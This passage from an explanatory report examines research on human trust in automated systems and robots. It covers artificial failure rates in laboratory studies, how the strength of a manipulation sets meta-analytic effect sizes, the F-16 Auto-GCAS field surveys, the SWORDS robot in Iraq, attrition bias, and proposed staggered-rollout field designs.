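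The researchers needed failures to happen within an hour, so their car missed half of all hazards, a rate at which no manufacturer could sell it. With one hazard about every four minutes, a car that missed one in 1,000 would take more than 60 hours of driving, on average, to miss one.

The same problem arises with any very reliable system. In 50 trials, an aid that is 80% reliable will fail about 10 times, but one that is 99.9% reliable will fail 0.05 times on average, so 95% of participants will never see it fail. If seeing a failure lowers a person's trust by one standard deviation, average trust in the 99.9% reliable aid will be only about 0.05 standard deviations lower than in a perfect one. An experimenter would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

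The participants can't learn much about such an aid either. After 50 correct answers in a row, a careful person can rule out failure rates above about 6%, but can't tell a 99.9% reliable aid from a 98% reliable one. Over a year of daily use, that difference could amount to hundreds of failures.

Results from frequent failures may not apply to rare ones. Someone who sees an automated aid fail on one image in five has good reason to keep checking it. If they had never seen it fail, they might stop checking and miss a failure, which then couldn't lower their trust. If they did notice a rare failure, it might shock them more and lower their trust further than a frequent one would. An experiment with ten failures in 50 trials can't show which of these two outcomes is more common when failures are rare.

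Researchers also choose failures that participants will notice. In pilot studies for the maze experiments, Robinette and colleagues tried robots that circled an obstacle, kept searching everywhere except near the exit, or got stuck against a wall. They dropped these versions because people took too long to realize anything was wrong, or never did. Some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The published effects therefore come from obvious failures, and the pilots suggest that less obvious ones would lower trust more slowly, if at all.

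A chatbot answering obscure questions or a speech recognizer in a noisy room may well be wrong one time in five. For systems like these, a session with frequent mistakes may represent ordinary use fairly well.

### How the manipulation sets the effect size

Ross's fourth experiment illustrates how much an effect size depends on how strongly the experimenter varies the factor. Raising the supposed student advisers' accuracy from 75% to 95% raised trust by 0.76 standard deviations, or roughly 0.04 per percentage point. If trust rose at this rate over a wider range of accuracy, experiments would give the following results.

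| Aids compared | Difference in accuracy | Effect on trust (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 0.2 |
| 85% and 95% | 10 points | 0.4 |
| 75% and 95% | 20 points | 0.8 |
| 55% and 95% | 40 points | 1.6 |

Trust depends on accuracy in the same way in all four experiments. Yet an analyst who pooled them with equal weights would report an average effect of 0.75 and a standard deviation of true effects of about 0.62, which is more than the 0.53 implied by McKenna and colleagues' full set of robot studies. Some of the heterogeneity in real meta-analyses may likewise reflect experimenters' choices.

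The ranking of factors by effect size also depends partly on how strongly researchers varied each factor. The 2011 robot analysis gave an average effect of 0.47 for robot attributes such as appearance. If each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.04 to the effect, accuracy would rank above robot attributes only if experimenters compared aids that differed by at least 12 percentage points. If they had all compared 90% with 95%, robot attributes would have ranked higher.

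For a single factor, analysts can largely fix this by recording the size of each manipulation and reporting the effect per ten percentage points of accuracy. They can't compare accuracy with appearance this way, because appearance isn't measured in percentage points. A fairer comparison would use the range among products a buyer could choose. If the available aids were between 97% and 99.5% accurate, accuracy would change trust by only about 0.1 on the scale above. But percentage points may be the wrong unit for very reliable systems. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but eliminates nine out of ten failures, which an experienced user might notice.

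Other features of the task can change an effect even when the manipulation stays the same. Wagner describes a simulated evacuation in which a robot made either some mistakes or none on the way to a meeting room. In the emergency that followed, the robot either led people to an exit or directed them from a fixed point to the next robot. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

| Guidance | Crowd running the other way | Followed, no earlier mistake | Followed, after a mistake |
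|---|---|---|---|
| Robot led the way | No | 75% | 60% |
| Robot led the way | Yes | 45% | Under 12% |
| Robot gave directions | No | 27% | 19% |
| Robot gave directions | Yes | 2% | 3% |

The robot's earlier mistakes lowered the share of people who followed it by more than 33 percentage points in one setting and by 15 and 8 points in two others. In the fourth, they made no real difference because almost nobody followed the robot anyway. A researcher who had tested only one of these settings could have concluded that mistakes matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the setting.

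### The case for laboratory control

Experimenters have good reasons to accept artificial tasks. In ordinary use, a more accurate system may also be newer or have better-trained operators, but in a simulation the experimenter can change accuracy alone. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) argues for virtual reality on the grounds that it is safe and repeatable and lets researchers program a robot's reliability directly. Real robots also fail in unplanned ways, as in the humanoid robot study that lost ten participants' data to technical problems.

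Some questions are also impossible to study realistically. No ethics board would let researchers start a fire, and even a fake one could injure people who panicked. Wagner proposes testing many factors in large simulations and then running a few realistic experiments on the most promising ones. This plan is sensible if researchers do run the realistic experiments, but the simulations would miss any factor that matters only when people feel they are in danger.

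Defenders can add that the direction of an effect may carry over to real use even if its size does not. The maze experiments support this idea, since the robot's failures lowered both trust and use in the bonus experiment and in the emergency, though by different amounts. The result from the live fire alarm doesn't contradict it, because 13 people per group were too few to rule out a modest drop. In the screening example, changing the stakes could eliminate the effect of accuracy but never reverse it. Operators anywhere are also unlikely to trust a system more because it makes more obvious mistakes.

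The direction of an effect is less certain for features of the situation. Online, when participants were given the emergency story, fewer chose an unfamiliar robot and more abandoned one that had failed. A designer who relied on those results would have expected people in a real building to be wary of a faulty guide robot and to need persuading to follow it. The staged fire showed the opposite problem, because everyone followed the robot.

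## Long-term and field studies

Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly over weeks, months or years, and field studies observe people using a working system in its ordinary setting. Both can capture influences on trust that were missing from the staged fire, where everyone followed the robot but nobody had to work with it afterwards. A guard who passed the same guide robot on every shift for a year would learn how often it failed, hear what colleagues thought of it and perhaps receive orders about when to use it. Both kinds of study are scarce, and even the best have weaknesses that a laboratory experiment avoids.

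### How few there are

For at least 30 years, researchers have wanted to know how trust changes with use. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the term "trust calibration" to a 1994 conference paper by Bauhs and Cooke and describe a 2006 study of whether people's calibration improves with practice. Yet in 2011, Hancock and colleagues wrote that research on robots had "mostly looked at the momentary state of trust" rather than at how it develops.

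The most detailed recent count is in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025), which reviewed 47 papers, published between 2013 and 2024, on robots that help older people through conversation, reminders or physical tasks. About 49% of the studies took place in laboratories and 11% in homes. People interacted with a real robot in only 23 of the 47, while 13 used simulations, pictures or videos and 11 used no robot at all. Only 25 of the studies included anyone aged 60 or over, partly because the review also accepted studies of carers.

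The 11% amounts to five studies with 40 participants altogether.

| Robot | People | What the robot did | How the researchers assessed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiago | 4 | Gave health tips and reminders, led games and exercises | Acceptance questionnaire, afterwards |
| Astro | 7 | Provided services as a companion | Usability and acceptance questionnaire |
| Nao | 8 | Talked about the weather, measured blood oxygen, played music | Acceptance questionnaire, afterwards |
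| ED | 10 | Told people with dementia how to make a cup of tea | Coded behavior and interviews |
| Ohmni | 11 | Let carers be present by video | Acceptance questionnaire, before and after |

The laboratory studies with a real robot were also small, but their median sample was about 23, compared with eight in the home studies. Gul and colleagues do not list how long each study lasted, though the title of the Ohmni paper, by Fiorini and others, describes a six-month case study.

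That paper is also the only one of the 47 in which researchers both put a robot in people's homes and gave them the same questionnaire before and after. The questionnaire covers ten aspects of acceptance, including trust. With 11 people, a before-and-after comparison has 80% power only if the average change is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in trust.

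Gul and colleagues suspect that older people feel more at ease in a laboratory, where an expert is present, than alone with a robot at home. If so, laboratory ratings would be too high. But they write that nobody yet knows whether trust in these robots rises or falls over time, and they plan longitudinal home studies to find out.

### Why researchers rarely run them

Long-term studies are scarce largely because they occupy robots for so long. A laboratory with one robot can test 30 people for an hour each in a week. If it lent the robot to 30 households for six months each, the study would take 15 years. With five robots, it would still take three years. Some teams do run small household studies. Gul and colleagues cite field trials of a mobile service robot in 16 private households, although that study is not among their 47 studies.

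Access is another obstacle, because the owner of a working system decides who may study it and what they may publish. In aviation, this can limit researchers to a case study of a single aircraft, such as *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), which examines how trust changes when people work with an autonomous system. Researchers may also have nothing to compare the system with. If an air force installs one collision-avoidance system in all its fighters, researchers cannot assign half of the pilots to a rival product.

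Software updates complicate long studies of almost any current system. If a company tracks its staff's trust in an AI assistant for six months and the supplier replaces the underlying model in the third month, a rise in trust could come from familiarity or from the better model. Freezing the software would solve the problem, but the staff would be using an outdated product by the end, and the findings might not apply to the current version.

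The inclusion rules of meta-analyses exclude some of the existing field evidence. Hancock and colleagues required trust to be "a directly measured outcome of an experimental manipulation." A survey of people using ordinary equipment has no manipulation, so a strict reading would exclude it. The team cannot have applied the rule strictly, because one of its performance correlations came from a paper on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation. Even under a looser rule, an analyst needs either means and standard deviations or a correlation, and field researchers often report interviews instead.

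### Three years with a collision-avoidance system

The most complete field evidence concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out under high acceleration, the system takes control, corrects the flight path and returns control to the pilot. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* quotes Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying that pilots "initially" did not really like a technology that takes full control of their aircraft. Between 2014 and the time of that article, the system saved four pilots.

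The slides *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarize research from 2015 to 2018 in which Lyons and others surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots in three yearly rounds.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% | Early errors; pilots knew little about the system |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% | A video of the system saving a student; more training |
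| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% | Saves widely known; system part of the pilot curriculum |

Lyons links the rise in the activation rate to growing direct experience, so the rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

In the first year, pilots' trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, what benefits they saw in it, and how much they expected automation in general to be perfect. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, concluded from that year's interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, with a healthy skepticism. Their conclusion is compatible with the less favorable description "moderate at best", because moderate trust may be appropriate when a new system is still making errors and few people understand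 it.

Pilots who blamed a fault on hardware could still trust the system's basic design. They also valued the chevrons on their display, which let them anticipate when the system would step in. Ho and colleagues had not expected this cue to affect how pilots flew, but found that it could. By the third year, according to Lyons, the chevrons were part of both training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the aircraft's gun). A half-hour experiment with the display would have been unlikely to reveal that pilots would come to use a safety feature as a flying aid.

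In the second year, pilots began to worry about a new kind of nuisance. In the third, their trust was very high although a fix was still on the way. Pilots had also practiced with a related recovery function that they could trigger themselves, so the system's maneuver was familiar.

These studies measured trust but provide much less evidence on reliance, because a pilot doesn't accept or reject each recovery the way a baggage screener accepts or rejects advice. The choice is whether to leave the system on. Policies varied by unit, and in the first year some units flew with it off or turned it off for formation flights.

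### Did trust really rise?

The number of survey participants fell by 46% between the first and third rounds, and Lyons does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. The project collected 721 surveys and interviews from about 500 F-16 pilots, so some must have taken part more than once. They may have repeated the survey, or answered one survey and given one interview in the same year.

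If the least trusting people stop responding, average trust rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 142 people answer the first survey and a share p of them answer the last. If trust and willingness to respond follow bell curves and correlate at ρ, the average rises by

ρ × φ(z) / p

standard deviations, where z is the cutoff that leaves a share p above it, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. With 77 of 142 remaining, this comes to 0.73ρ. If only the most trusting stayed (ρ = 1), average trust would appear to rise by 0.73 standard deviations, almost a large effect. A more plausible correlation of 0.3 gives 0.22.

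New arrivals can also raise average trust without any individual's trust changing. If experienced pilots stay at 4 on a seven-point scale while new ones, who learned about the system in training, start at 6, average trust will rise from 4.0 to 4.8 once the newcomers make up 40% of the force.

Trust probably did rise in the Auto-GCAS study, since neither explanation is likely to account for the whole change. The interviews and surveys agreed, and the researchers found trust in the third year to be higher on average and far more uniform. Pilots also can't easily stop flying the F-16 just because they dislike one of its systems, so few would have left over a loss of trust, although it may have made some less willing to answer questions.

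The cause of the rise in trust is harder to identify. Between the first and third years, the system saved several pilots, a video of one save spread, training improved, more pilots experienced an activation, and engineers worked on the nuisance problem. The researchers also contributed to the rise by giving their results to the engineers to improve the system. The study therefore describes a system whose developers were responding to trust research. Another air force that installed the same equipment without that support might see a smaller rise.

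The first survey also came too late to be a true baseline. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* dates the survey's release to April, two months after the press covered the system's first save, of an F-16 in Syria. Lyons lists an early save as a strong boost to trust in the first year. Pilots may therefore have trusted the system less before they heard of any save than when they were first surveyed.

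The study also had no comparison group, such as pilots of a similar aircraft without the system. The project sampled 70 F-22 pilots as well, but Lyons reports only the F-16 results.

For these reasons, the study is weaker evidence than an experiment about any single factor. It is still stronger evidence that trained operators can come to trust a system that takes control away from them, because its participants did so in the aircraft, with their lives at risk.

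In a meta-analysis it would count for nothing, because the slides give no average ratings. If they did, an analyst could treat the 142 and 77 surveyed pilots as two groups and calculate the change in trust with a sampling variance of

1/142 + 1/77 = 0.020

which is the variance of a laboratory experiment with 200 participants. Few studies of trust in robots are that precise.

### Agreements and conflicts with the laboratory

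Lyons calls performance the key driver of trust in the second year, and experiments with students and crowdworkers also show that people trust a system more when it works better. In the first year, pilots' general expectations of automation were related to their trust in this system, which conflicts with the near-zero, and probably mistaken, estimate for human factors in the 2011 robot analysis.

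**Novelty.** A new gadget can attract people because it is new. Suppose that a robot's friendly voice raises trust by 0.6 standard deviations in the first session, and that the effect halves every two weeks. An hour-long experiment would measure an effect of 0.6, but the effect would fall to about 0.04 after eight weeks and average 0.07 over six months. A manufacturer who paid for the voice because of the experiment would get about a ninth of the expected benefit over those six months.

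Novelty can also lower trust at first, as it did for the F-16 pilots, who began wary and became more trusting. The direction of the effect probably depends on what the system does. People can tire of a companion robot's entertainment, while pilots see a system that takes over the controls as a threat until experience shows its value. Single-session experiments would overestimate long-run trust in the robot and underestimate it in the control system, so no general correction for novelty is possible.

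**Recovery after failures.** Yang, Schemanske and Searle found in their picture-recognition experiment that an aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. Trust can still rise overall if failures are rare enough, which may explain why the pilots' trust rose despite early errors and nuisance problems. If each failure lowers trust by three units and each success raises it by one, then over 100 uses an aid that is right 70% of the time would lose 20 units of trust, one that is right 80% of the time would gain 20, and one that is right 99% of the time would gain 96. Laboratory aids fail often, so experiments tend to show trust falling.

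Over time, people can also learn why a system failed. A pilot can ask an engineer, learn that a sensor was faulty and hear that someone has replaced it, while a participant whose robot stops in a corner has no way to find out why. Lyons found that technical information and what pilots blamed for an error were key to how they reacted.

By the third year, trust in the collision avoidance system was universal, although about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, if the activation rate means what it seems to. Those pilots' trust must then have come from something else, such as training, briefings or other pilots' stories. Lyons calls the video of the student's save "kind of legendary" and identifies it as the tipping point. The test pilots' reputation also helped. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) is a separate case study of those test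 pilots' trust.

Most laboratory experiments exclude social influence by design, because participants who talk to one another would spoil the comparison. These experiments can isolate what people learn from their own experience, but they can't predict trust in a workplace where one vivid story reaches everyone. The meta-analyses offer little help, since Yu's estimate for social influence is based on only nine studies.

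Shared stories also reduce the information in a field sample, because pilots who influence one another do not give independent answers. Several effects from one paper have the same problem. If answers within a squadron correlate at only 0.1, 100 pilots in four squadrons of 25 provide about as much information as 29 independent pilots. An analyst who treated all 100 as independent would give the study more than three times its proper weight.

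Laboratory participants can usually choose whether to rely on a system, but at work the employer often decides, and reliance may then have nothing to do with trust. Suppose half of a force's pilots must fly with a system on and the other half with it off. Those who use it rate their trust one standard deviation higher because they have seen it work. Across the whole force, trust and use would correlate at 0.45, which counts as a large effect, although no pilot chose whether to use the system. A researcher who read this as evidence that trust leads to use would be mistaken, because here use led to trust.

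The Auto-GCAS surveys recorded how much pilots trusted the system, and by the third year the pilots found it understandable and predictable. These results are reassuring, but they don't show that pilots would notice if the system stopped working properly. Very high and universal trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an early argument by Knee and Schryver that consistently reliable performance can lead operators to accept a machine's actions without question.

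### The SWORDS robot in Iraq

Hancock and colleagues opened their 2011 article with a case in which distrust supposedly made a machine useless. SWORDS was a small tracked robot, armed with a machine gun, that a soldier controlled remotely. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. Hancock and colleagues, citing a 2010 paper by Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, wrote that the robot was fully operational but never used in the field because soldiers distrusted it after malfunctions made it move unexpectedly.

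Reports from the time support only part of this account. The gun seems never to have fired in combat. Ward (2007), in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*, noted that there were no reports of combat use and that a lack of funding was holding up 80 more robots. But the 3rd Infantry Division had used the three robots for surveillance and guard duty, according to the Army's deputy project manager, whom Shay (2010) quotes in *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper that argues against armed ground robots.

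Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes an executive of the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, who said that, for safety reasons, senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending the robots on combat missions. The Army instead put the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags, and the executive asked why it didn't just put the gun on a tripod.

The little evidence about the soldiers suggests that they liked the robot. In National Defense's *Rifle toting robots go into battles in Iraq*, the program manager reported positive feedback and said that soldiers wanted 20 more immediately. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) attributes the request for 20 more to the commander of the brigade that had the robots. A program manager has an interest in passing on praise, and a commander's request doesn't show what the troops thought. Still, both reports would be hard to explain if soldiers had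 refused to use the robot.

The best support for the distrust story is a remark by Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems. He told a 2008 conference that the turret had moved without a command, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it." He did not say whether "everybody" included the soldiers in Iraq. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), Foster-Miller's spokesperson called the story of the moving gun an "urban legend." She acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company responded by doubling the wiring and the solder. In the third, the motor overheated and shut down during a test on a steep slope, and the robot slid back down. Foster-Miller's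 account is also self-interested, but it is specific, and Fahey confirmed to Danger Room that the robots were still in Iraq.

Malfunctions, or the memory of them, most likely made senior officials unwilling to risk an accident. Fahey warned that one serious mishap could delay armed robots by 10 to 20 years. Technical problems and a lack of money also played a part. Nobody seems to have measured the soldiers' trust, so the case can't show that they lacked it.

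The corrected story casts more doubt on the pooled averages than the original does. Suppose a researcher had surveyed 60 soldiers who operated SWORDS and found an average trust of 5.5 out of 7. If the general who kept the robots behind sandbags had given them a 2, adding that rating would have lowered the average only to 5.4. The average would barely reflect the view of the one person who controlled how the robots were used.

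Experiments sample volunteers who are given a system to use. They leave out the commanders, hospital managers and safety officers who decide whether anyone receives it, and who face different risks. A soldier may think mostly about whether a robot will draw fire away from the patrol, while an official may think mostly about how one accident would affect the whole program. A pooled estimate of operators' trust doesn't measure how officials weigh such risks, however many studies it includes.

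SWORDS also shows how lack of use can prevent trust from recovering. The Foster-Miller executive described a chicken-and-egg problem in which the Army had not worked out tactics for armed ground robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. F-16 pilots saw Auto-GCAS improve because they kept flying with it through its early errors. Army leaders who kept SWORDS behind sandbags could learn nothing new about how it would behave on patrol.

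Context may affect trust more than the machine does. SWORDS was a weapon mounted on a Talon, a robot that bomb-disposal teams also used. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb-disposal unit that called its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for troops wounded in action. The name suggests that this robot was also a Talon. Averaging the unit's affection with the officials' caution would indicate moderate trust in Talon robots, which would misrepresent both groups.

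### Who is left to study

Field researchers can study only systems that are still in use. There are three years of data on Auto-GCAS, which stayed in use despite its early errors, but none on SWORDS, which never got beyond three robots. If researchers mostly follow systems that succeed, the field literature will overstate how often trust grows with experience.

The same selection occurs among users wherever use is voluntary. Suppose that 1,000 people try an AI assistant that is right 95% of the time, and that anyone who sees a mistake in the first five uses stops using it. About 226 people will leave. Each of them has seen at least one error in at most five answers, so they believe it fails at least 20% of the time, four times the true rate. The 774 who stay have seen five correct answers in a row. A researcher who surveys users a month later will find high trust and miss the people who left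 after an early mistake.

People who choose to try a new system are also unusual. Drivers who paid extra for a partly automated car presumably expected to trust it, as did clinicians who volunteered to pilot a diagnostic aid. Their trust may hold up well over a year because they were inclined to forgive the system's mistakes. Laboratory experiments with random assignment are less prone to this bias because skeptics have to use the system too, if only for an hour. The Auto-GCAS study largely avoided the problem because pilots did not choose their equipment. However, its findings come from highly trained people using one life-saving system that rarely intervenes, and they may not carry over to an office worker who consults a chatbot 20 times a day.

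Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing people could change a result. Suppose 142 people join a study, 77 remain at the end, and 69 of those 77 report high trust. Researchers would usually report that 90% had high trust. If all 65 of the missing people had low trust, the true figure would be 49%, and if they all had high trust, it would be 94%. This range doesn't depend on why people left. Such ranges are often uncomfortably wide, which is a good reason to spend money on finding the people who left before recruiting new ones.

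### Better field designs

Organizations rarely install or update a system everywhere on the same day. If they randomize the order of this staggered rollout, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison group with little extra effort. Hypothetically, the Air Force could have drawn lots to decide which squadrons received the fix for the nuisance problem just after the first survey and which received it just after the second.

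| Average trust (1 to 7) | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early squadrons | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Late squadrons | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

Trust rose by 0.9 in the early squadrons. It also rose by 0.3 in the squadrons still waiting for the fix, perhaps because of a well-publicized save, so the effect of the fix is 0.6. A before-and-after comparison of the early squadrons alone would give 0.9. Every squadron has the fix by the end, which makes the design easier to defend than one that withholds a safety improvement.

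The number of squadrons matters more than the number of pilots. There are only 20 ways to choose three squadrons out of six, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With eight squadrons, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.03. Pilots in the late squadrons may also hear good reports from the early ones, which would make the fix look less effective than it is.

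Yearly surveys miss changes in trust that appear and fade between them. If a failure lowers trust and the loss halves every month, less than 2% of it will remain after six months. A weekly question, answered on a phone in a few seconds, would show the drop and the recovery. It would also show whether people who quit had been giving steadily lower ratings, which would make the remaining sample too favorable. If their last ratings matched everyone else's, dropout would be less of a concern. Answering the same question every week may itself make people think harder about the system, so it would be sensible to ask some participants only at the start and end.

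Linking usage logs to trust ratings would let researchers compare what people did with a system to how they felt about it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched people's ChatGPT histories with their submissions to online studies, though they did not measure trust. A team that added a weekly trust rating to records like these could test whether trust falls before people stop using a system or only afterwards, which neither logs nor ratings can show alone.

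Linking each pilot's Auto-GCAS activations to that pilot's trust ratings would separate the effect of personal experience from the effect of stories heard in the squadron. The log would also have to record whether the system was on by choice or by order. Participants need a guarantee that their employer won't see the linked data, because a pilot who worries about being questioned by a commander has a reason to report more trust than he feels.

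At present, three years of research with fighter pilots has less influence on a pooled estimate than a one-afternoon study of 30 students. Whatever the design, field researchers could make their results far more useful by also publishing the average and standard deviation of trust in each round, the number of people who took part in more than one round, and the correlation between those people's ratings. Without the correlation, an analyst can't tell how precise a change is. For 77 people measured twice, the standard error of the change is about 0.16 standard deviations if the two ratings are unrelated and 0.07 if they correlate at 0.8.
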